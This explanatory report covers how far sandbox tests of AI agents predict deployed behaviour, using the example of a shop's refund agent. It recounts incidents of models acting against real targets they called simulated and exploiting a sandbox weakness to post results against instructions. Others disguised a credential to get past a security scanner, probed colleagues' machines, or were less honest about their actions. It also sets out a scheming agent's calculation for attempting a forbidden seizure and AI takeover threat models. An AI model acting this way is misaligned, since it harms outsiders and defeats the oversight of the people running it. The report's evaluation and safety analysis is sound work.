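| Model | How it described its target | Effect of evidence that the target was real | What reliably stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A simulation | It said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet, which ended its original plan |
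| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | It backed off in 5.5% of replays that showed a real company's name, and in none with a fictional name | A sentence inserted into its own reasoning saying that the situation was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | Almost none: it acted against the company in 67% of replays instead of 69% | A note from the operator forbidding access |

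Changing only the evidence that the company was real affected how often the internal research model backed off, so a mistaken belief did contribute to harm in that case. Strong hints changed Mythos 5's statements but not its actions. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so its mistake was about permission, and a rule that covers only fictional targets would have missed it.

The experiments don't settle whether Mythos 5 was sincerely wrong or was making excuses. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 places where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. But such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The replays also began after the model had taken many steps, and other AI models simulated some of the replies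 and graded much of the behaviour. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which may clarify some of this.

AISI's tests offer some outside support. According to Taraz and colleagues, the institute's incident report describes agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that real people were involved. This evidence isn't fully independent, because nine of AISI's ten runs with unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5.

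Clear instructions helped more than clues. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay that started from the point where its original target disappeared. But reminders became less effective within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A shop could tell its refund agent to treat every customer as real, but it would have to repeat the instruction often and still have the payment system enforce the cap.

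### More convincing simulations

The easiest response to evaluation awareness is to set aside runs in which the agent mentions a test. In a 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic chose its main examples from runs where the model hadn't said it was in an evaluation. Anthropic concedes that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. The method can also skew the remaining sample, since agents may be most likely to suspect a test when the opportunity to misbehave is most tempting.

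Testers can make the environment more convincing by adding years of dull correspondence, customers who contradict themselves and evidence that leads nowhere. This takes a lot of work, and each addition may introduce a new inconsistency. More detail also doesn't help if the scenario has no plausible counterpart in real use. Before building a scenario, testers should be able to say what situation it represents and how the agent would come to face it.

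Realistic tests may create another problem if agents learn that anything, however convincing, could be fake. Mythos 5 described the real internet as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic found no single cause for this kind of reasoning in the model's training, so nobody has shown that realistic tests produced it. But the more closely tests resemble the world, the less an agent can judge from appearances whether other people might get hurt.

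Better simulations also can't always show whether a model sincerely believes that its environment is simulated. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did harm only after saying that their environment was simulated, which was true in this case. The result is compatible with a model that would never harm a real person, but also with one that would persuade itself that the real internet was simulated and do harm there.

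### Real cases without invented people

Testers can rebuild a situation from real use instead of inventing one. Williams and colleagues proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. The shop could do this with last year's complaints, which already contain plausible names, a history and the usual confusion.

When Li and colleagues deleted and regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, which is difficult for a developer whose new model has no users yet. The shop would also need permission to use its customers' messages, and replacing names and addresses to protect those customers could introduce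 the same kind of clues it was trying to avoid.

In a live test, the refund agent can't correctly conclude that its customers are imaginary, because they are real people who will receive real money. However, those customers also bear the consequences of its mistakes. Real consequences don't guarantee that the agent will take them seriously, as the incidents of 2026 showed. It may still think that it is in a test, and in a capped trial it would be partly right.

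Project Deal, with its one honoured market and three copies, suggests a compromise. The shop could have its agent decide a hundred real refund requests and give it the same confirmation each time, but carry out only ten of its decisions and have staff handle the other ninety requests. If the agent receives the same information in every case, it has no more reason to suspect the ninety than the ten. In the formula above, *qₛ* and *q_d* would be equal for the two groups, so suspicion couldn't make the agent behave differently in the ninety cases without consequences.

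This design exposes fewer customers to the agent's mistakes, but it needs twice the work for most requests, and the customers would still have to agree to let the agent read their messages. It also works only for single decisions, because if a customer whose refund never arrived wrote back to complain, the agent would learn that its confirmation had been false.

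## How far do sandbox results carry over to deployment?

Even an agent that never suspects it is being tested can fail after release in ways its sandbox didn't show. *Transfer* is the extent to which a sandbox result holds in deployment. One obstacle to transfer is that a released agent handles far more cases than testers can give it.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the refund agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

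(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a sandbox test of n independent trials produces no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate under the test conditions. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one failure.

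After 1,000 runs without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A retailer that used it for 100,000 requests a day might then see 300 failures a day. If each one were a mistaken £40 refund, the retailer would lose £12,000 a day, which it might tolerate for a week, but it could not tolerate 300 emails a day that disclosed customers' addresses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 runs can't show that. To rule out more than one failure a day, the retailer would need 300,000 runs without a failure.

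Failures this rare have already mattered. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude broke into real organisations' systems in only six of 141,006 runs.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

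Testers can run many copies of a software agent at once. At the GAP study's cost per result, 300,000 runs with imitation tools would cost about $2,100. But the runs also have to be independent. If testers give the agent the same 300 complaints a thousand times each, they learn little about how it handles other complaints. If the agent's failures depend mainly on the complaint, the effective sample size is 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%.

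Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a specified harmful response, including requests that hadn't produced one in the test. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the sample grew, and the paper used this trend to forecast behaviour in samples up to a thousand times as large.

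Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 complaints has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a wrong payment, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 500 chance. If the trend continued, 100,000 complaints would include one with a chance of about 1 in 50. The forecast fails if later complaints come from a different source, such as a new group of fraudsters. Tiny probabilities are also harder to estimate for an agent that takes fifty steps than for a model that writes a single reply.

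### Simulated customers are too easy to please

In many tests of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders and has to follow the company's policies. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

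The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. These simulated customers gave every detail at the start, stayed polite and tried something else without complaint when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. A real customer with a cracked kettle may write only "it's broken" and get annoyed when the agent asks for an order number.

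It may be hard to make simulations more lifelike. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to copy the human habits they had observed. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Another way to simulate users is to train a model on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which assistants appeared substantially less capable with users simulated this way. This might be because the simulation was more realistic, but a bad simulation can also lower an agent's score. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators and found that the agent also succeeded less often with them, which they attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following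 instructions. One simulator sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

The choice of model to simulate the customer can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A shop that switched customer models between tests could therefore mistake the higher score for an improvement in its agent.

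The same researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five attempts with simulated customers, but it succeeded on them 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the difference between the simulated and human results is probably chance, because five attempts are too few to establish how hard a task is, and tasks chosen for extreme results tend to have less extreme results the next time.

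The agent also served some people worse than others. It completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Tests with simulated customers couldn't show this gap because those customers didn't represent different groups. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current agent may show a different gap, but a shop would have to test with a range of real customers to find out.

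Simulated customers often grade the agent as well. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three existing methods for checking whether such customers are realistic. None detected a simulated customer that gave one agent unfairly favourable feedback, even though this changed the agents' scores and rankings.

Automatic scoring doesn't solve this. τ-bench passes an agent if the database ends in the expected state. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful, and 33% of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers aren't ideal judges either, because someone who receives a refund against the shop's policy has no reason to complain. The shop needs to know both whether the refund was correct and how the customer felt.

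Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. But their human participants were playing roles with no money at stake, and someone who is really £40 short may be more persistent than they were.

### Many agents, many months and determined attackers

Testers often examine one agent at a time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of what is missing from its tests of agents' abilities. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment typically changes only when the agent changes it.

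These omissions matter because some failures only happen with more than one agent. OpenAI's agents divided the attack on Hugging Face among themselves, which nobody could have seen by watching a single agent. The refund agent could make the more ordinary mistake of paying a customer twice. If the customer sends the same complaint by email and through the website, two copies of the agent could open the order at the same moment, both see that it hasn't been refunded, and each pay £40. A trial with one copy would never reveal this. A hundred copies form 4,950 pairs that could interfere with each other.

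Copies of an agent also tend to share its mistakes. If one copy misreads a new policy, the others probably will too, so 300 failures might all happen on the morning the policy changes instead of over the whole day. An average failure rate from a sandbox doesn't measure this clustering. Staff who could correct three wrong refunds an hour may be unable to handle 300 at once.

Some faults take months to appear, such as mistakes that the agent saves in its notes. If the agent has a 0.5% chance each day of saving a mistake that nobody removes, the chance that its notes contain at least one is about 3% after a week and 59% after 180 days. For such faults, *n* in the 3/n rule should be the number of long periods of continuous use, and a shop may be able to observe only a few of those before release.

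An attacker who learns may be the hardest thing to imitate in a sandbox. Testers usually write the attacks in advance instead, as in the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government testers from eight countries and the European Commission gave agents tasks, mostly drawn from public collections, that involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some, the agent had a harmless job, but a file it opened contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to an outsider. All the tools were simulated, which made the test less realistic but prevented accidental harm.

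A fixed set of attacks allows a fair comparison between agents, but real fraudsters change their approach when it fails and repeat it when it works. Suppose the agent rejects 999 of 1,000 forged receipts in a test. The failure rate is 0.1%, but the receipt that got through may work nine times out of ten. Once a fraudster finds it, he will send it again and share it with others. The failure rate after release depends on how quickly the attackers learn and how quickly the shop responds.

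The 3/n rule doesn't cover this, because it holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Singh and colleagues warn that testers may try only harmless faults, outdated attacks or attackers with unrealistic access. They suggest hiding some test cases from developers so they can't fit an agent to the test. The shop could also pay skilled people to attack its copy for several weeks and let them adjust to each refusal. That would show how much effort a successful fraud takes, which is more useful than the share of a fixed list of attacks that the agent rejects.

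### Work that passes the test but isn't finished

Automatic tests can miss faults that a person would notice immediately. METR has studied this in programming, where a test can check whether code works but can't easily check whether anyone would want to maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original human programmers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions in detail and found none ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would take 26 minutes on average to fix one of those four, while the original tasks had taken people about 1.3 hours.

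The sample was small, and METR's own staff made the judgements. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger study, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The AI wrote the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

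Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the reviewers' scores, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

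METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of better work. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again. Clearer instructions might also have improved the agents' work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one solution, so the tests may reject others that are equally valid. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked. Still, testers can't assume that a sandbox score is always too high, so people need to review some of the failures as well as the successes.

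Part of the refund agent's work is similarly hard to check. A database check can confirm that the agent paid the right customer £40 and marked the order correctly, but it would miss an email in which the agent blamed her for dropping the kettle.

### Options too dangerous to offer

Testers can reduce all these gaps by using more people, longer trials and better attackers. These methods can't reduce the gap for decisions that are too dangerous to leave to an untested agent. A shop can observe how its agent spends within a £50 limit, but it can't safely give the agent access to the company's whole bank account to see what it would do.

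*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses what the academic John Danaher called the "safety test objection", the optimistic view that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should reveal whether an AI is safe before release. According to the article, this would work if people could correctly judge an AI's motives by observing it, and if good behaviour carried over reliably from weaker systems to more capable ones. Neither is safe to assume, the article argues, because release changes the context in which the AI acts.

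The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the most extreme case in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024): the first moment, if one ever comes, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. If they did try, nobody could learn from the mistake and run the test again.

Carlsmith doesn't think this makes success impossible. He points out that people can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as when they catch an AI trying to take over. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try, such as the moon landing. Engineers prepared for it in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The central worry with AI is that no safe situation may be similar enough to the dangerous one.

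An agent's own calculations could make the two situations differ. Suppose an agent would gain *G* if it seized something forbidden, would lose *L* if people stopped it, and has a probability *s* of success. If it cares only about these outcomes, it will try when

s × G > (1 − s) × L, or s > L ÷ (G + L).

If a dishonest agent would gain nine times as much from succeeding as it would lose from failing, it tries once its chance of success exceeds 10%. In a well-built sandbox, that chance is close to zero, so the agent would behave exactly like an honest one in every run, and a million clean runs would not be enough to distinguish the two. Evaluation awareness worsens the problem but isn't required, since the agent could correctly believe an opportunity was real and still decline it because it would probably fail.

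A reckless agent can raise the same difficulty as a scheming one. It might behave well with small sums only because they never tempted it to take a shortcut. In both cases, testers have to infer what an agent will do with harmful options from what it did with harmless ones. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith treats this as a central difficulty because people can't directly and safely test whether an AI would reject a dangerous option.

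*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more pessimistic. It argues that people will have to rely on a theory of how AI minds work for at least some parts of a system's design, and that this theory will have to be right on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world. It also argues that people probably can't align AI systems smarter than themselves without a science of how those systems think.

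One reply is that developers will have many chances to learn before any system becomes that powerful. If abilities grow gradually, each generation provides evidence about the next. Testers can also raise the stakes gradually within a generation. The shop could raise its daily limit from £500 to £1,000 and then £2,000, each time writing down what it expects the agent to do before looking at the result. A series of correct predictions would give the shop some reason to trust its next one.

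This works well for refunds because a £1,000 limit is much like a £500 limit, and the shop can survive a wrong prediction. It works less well where an agent's options change suddenly. In the example above, the calculating agent would look honest when its chance of success was 2%, 5% or 9%, then act dishonestly at 10%. Testers would need to know where such a threshold might be, or keep the agent's chance of success far below it. Carlsmith favours the second approach for the extreme case and thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over.

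A second reply is that research can show how models *generalise*, or behave in situations unlike those in their training. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every imaginable input. He compares this with image-recognition models, which can be reliable enough for practical use on unfamiliar images even though they make some errors that no human would. He also says that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power.

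Developers can do some of this research in sandboxes. They could train a model to misbehave only when a large prize appears to be within reach, then ask a separate team to find the fault using low-stakes tests. The more often the team succeeded, the more trust a clean result from the same tests would deserve, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

The replies are convincing for a shop, which can make most of its decisions small and recoverable. For the most dangerous decisions, they reduce the uncertainty but leave a final step untested, because testing it would mean running the experiment that people are trying to avoid.

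### The weakest-link rule

An owner with several kinds of evidence still has to decide how much they support together. Singh and colleagues propose grading each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong. For a claim *D* about deployment, the owner first lists every kind of evidence whose failure would on its own invalidate the claim. If this list is Rel(D), and *e(d)* is the grade of item *d*, the claim's support is at most

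L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D).

The minimum replaces an average because strong evidence on one point can't make up for missing evidence on another. Evidence of unclear quality counts as missing. The owner can't remove an item from the list just because its grade is inconvenient.

One of their examples grades the claim that an agent can safely use real accounts because it does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, the self-hosted websites and imitation tools described earlier. The tests can provide strong evidence in two respects, since they record everything the agent does and anyone can repeat them. The evidence about attacks and real consequences is weak if the tests include no hidden malicious instructions and no irreversible effects. Evidence that permission controls would contain the agent in a real account is absent, so the whole claim is also graded "absent", however high the agent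 scores. The tests support only the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the sandbox.

The shop could apply the rule to the claim that its agent can handle all refunds up to £50 for a year. The grades here are illustrative, and the headings are simpler than the fifteen that Singh and colleagues use.

| Evidence the claim needs | After 10,000 runs in a copy of the shop | After a month-long capped trial as well |
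|---|---|---|
| Complete records of decisions | Strong | Strong |
| Limits that work on real payments | Absent | Moderate |
| Behaviour with real customers | Weak | Moderate |
| Resistance to fraudsters who adapt | Weak | Weak |
| Reliability over a year | Absent | Weak |
| **Support for the claim** | **Absent** | **Weak** |

Another 90,000 runs in the copy would not change the first result. After the trial, the shop would need better evidence about both fraud and long use before the grade could rise. Narrowing the claim to the next month would remove the need for a year of evidence, but the grade would still be "weak" because of the evidence about fraud.

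The rule helps find the next test to run, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. It can also give two claims the same grade when one has a single weak point and the other has six. Singh and colleagues add that even strong grades on every part don't prove a claim, because the parts may interact. The result also depends on the owner's list. An owner who never thought of two agents paying the same refund wouldn't look for evidence about it.

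A hard limit can help by changing what the owner has to prove. Suppose the owner claims that the agent will never pay out more than £500 a day in wrong refunds. If the payment system enforces that cap, the claim depends mainly on the payment system rather than on the agent, and staff can test the system by trying to exceed the limit. Singh and colleagues allow a control to replace evidence about the agent in this way, provided that the control is backed by its own evidence and does not depend on the agent.

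Restricting an agent's access partly avoids the problem of dangerous options. Testers may be unable to show that the agent would never misuse the company's bank account, but they can show that it has no access to the account. This second claim is narrower and holds only while the restriction stays in place.

### Controlled and live tests answer different questions

A sandbox result can also mislead when someone applies it to the wrong question. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that people use "LLM agent performance" to mean several measurements. A test can compare models, compare complete agents, or check whether either comparison holds when conditions change.

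To compare two models, the shop should give them the same instructions, tools, memory and customers, preferably in a frozen copy of the shop. Any difference in scores beyond chance then comes from the models. To choose between two finished products, the shop should let each supplier use its own instructions and tools, because it will be buying those along with the model. A product with a weaker model may score higher because the software around the model is better.

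Zhu and colleagues compare the controlled test to a wind tunnel, where engineers measure two wings in the same airflow. The measurement is valid for that airflow but doesn't guarantee how either wing will perform in a storm. They give a similar example of two web research tests. BrowseComp lets agents search the live internet, which shows how they handle changing pages and search results. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same fixed set of documents, which makes it easier to tell whether a failure came from the model.

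This argument is about how to interpret tests, and it doesn't show how much fixed and live results usually differ. In their comparison, Zhou and colleagues measured one such difference, of up to 14 percentage points for the kind of customer the refund agent would serve.

A live trial and a controlled one therefore can't replace each other. If the agent does worse with fifty real customers than in the copy, the shop won't know whether to blame the customers, a busy week or a change in the payment provider's software. It can separate these causes by replaying the difficult cases in the copy, as with Andon Labs' digital clones. Zhu and colleagues would also have the shop decide beforehand which conditions to vary, such as the season, the customers' language or the number of agents at work. If the agent handles claims equally well under all of them, the shop can draw a broader conclusion about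 it, but only for those conditions.

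## Who oversees these tests, and how does an agent move from sandbox to release?

The company that built or bought an agent usually has to judge, after testing, how much authority the agent should have. In a *staged release*, the company widens the agent's access one step at a time, and each step depends on the results of the last.

### Four stages for the refund agent

The shop could write the following plan before its trial begins. The numbers are illustrative, and a "serious error" means a wrong payment or an email that reveals private information.

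| Stage | Criterion for advancing | Trigger for stopping | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions only:** the agent drafts decisions and replies | 3,000 drafts without a serious error | A draft contains another customer's details | Switch off the drafts, and staff carry on as before |
| **Approved actions:** staff release each payment and email | 300 requests without a serious error, counting errors that staff blocked | Staff miss more than one in ten errors planted in the queue | Return to suggestions |
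| **Capped autonomy:** the agent acts alone, up to £50 per case and £500 per day | 900 requests without a serious error, and no success for hired fraudsters | Any leaked address, or any attempt to get round a limit | Withdraw the credentials, recover what money they can and return to approved actions |
| **Wider access:** the agent takes more requests, and the cap rises at each review | A clean sample of cases before each rise | Any earlier trigger, or more wrong refunds than staff can correct in a day | Restore the last cap that worked |

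Evidence is easiest to gather at the suggestions stage. If the shop receives 1,200 requests a day, the agent can draft an answer to every one while staff decide the cases as usual. Staff then examine the drafts that disagree with their own decisions, along with a sample of the emails. They would have 3,000 drafts in two and a half days. If they found no serious errors, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such errors below about 0.1%. This method misses any mistake that staff also make. Staff also need to decide each case before they see the draft, or they may just agree with it.

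Drafts can't show how customers respond to the agent, so the later stages use real cases, which arrive more slowly. If the agent gets one request in a hundred, it handles 12 a day, so it would need 25 days to handle 300 requests and another 75 to handle 900 more. Handling 300 requests without an error would only rule out error rates above about 1%, and handling 900 would only rule out rates above about 0.33%.

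In the plan's approval stage, errors that staff block still count against the agent, and planted errors are used to test the staff.

The shop also needs to keep its support team during the capped stage, so that someone can go back to approving the agent's actions when something goes wrong. The agent should also return to needing approval when its model is replaced or its instructions are rewritten, since the earlier results came from a different agent.

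### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026 with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave its staff limited, monitored use of the model and then saw failures that earlier tests had missed.

Previous models usually stopped at a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better way. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on Slack, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work.

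OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark, also built on the method and gave credit. The leak did no obvious damage, but if it had, nobody could have reversed it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

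OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed the session.

The refund agent shows why the sequence of tool calls matters. Suppose a customer complains about a £300 sofa, and the agent opens six cases and pays £50 on each. Every payment is within both caps, so a monitor that checks one tool call at a time would approve all six.

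Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model explored other machines under its user's account without good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but it timed out.

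"Low severity" is too mild a rating for a command that did no harm only because it failed. Owners should grade a near miss by what the action could have done. The replays were also an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access to its long-running model. It published this on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a hacking test, and the company wasn't running its monitors on it. The long-running model is a good example of a staged release, but a staged release can't protect people from uses that bypass its stages.

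### Who approves the next stage?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out three stages for all its most advanced models. Models run in sandboxes during research, then go to employees for practical work, and finally to customers, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring at the research stage, when it knows least about a model's *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

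OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the November document, decisions about the stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but this wording doesn't specify when a review is compulsory.

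### Safety cases before training

Many industries where accidents can kill people require a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Unlike a test report, a safety case must also explain why the results justify deployment.

Developers conventionally make the argument that a system is safe before deploying it. That was too late for the incidents of 2026, in which agents did harm before release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

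The case would cover how the training discourages misconduct, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors detect trouble. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would also track how often a model recognises a test and block the run if that rate reached a set level. They would store the agents' records in a form nobody can alter.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's checks on the people involved. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its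 findings.

For the refund agent, the shop might claim that wrong refunds can't cost more than £500 in a day, because the payment system enforces that cap and staff have tried and failed fifty times to exceed it. A colleague writing the dissent might point out that the cap resets at midnight, so the agent could pay out £500 at 11.59pm and another £500 two minutes later, while staff are asleep.

Individual vetoes make a panel much stricter than a majority vote. If each of *k* reviewers independently recognises a dangerous run with probability *r*, the probability that at least one stops it is

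1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With three reviewers and an *r* of 0.5, the panel would stop the run 87.5% of the time if one objection is enough, but only half the time if a majority is required. The one-objection rule also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, the panel stops 27% of them, compared with about 3% under majority voting. The reviewers at OpenAI aren't independent, though. They read the same document and work for a company that wants to train the model, so the real gain is probably smaller.

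OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later stages in which employees and customers use the model.

### When the companies stopped testing

OpenAI had already slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research systems, then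 let individual projects resume after checking them. A significant number of Astra projects had to wait for more secure environments.

OpenAI's monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

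An hour is much better than the three days that agents spent attacking Hugging Face, but it can still be too long. Mythos 5's malicious software, for example, ran on outside systems within about an hour. If nobody can undo an action, the system has to hold it until someone has checked it.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August that it had also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

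In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. The company then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. Internal tests had therefore stopped the model before it reached the public.

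All these pauses were voluntary, and the companies that declared them decided when to end them. A company that stops alone may lose ground to a rival. thezvi suggested that Anthropic should respond by holding back its own next large model unless somebody caught up. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An outsider could check whether a company follows its own rules. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements differ considerably, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

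| Evaluator | Question | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
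| Goodfire | What do models' inner workings reveal during training? | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

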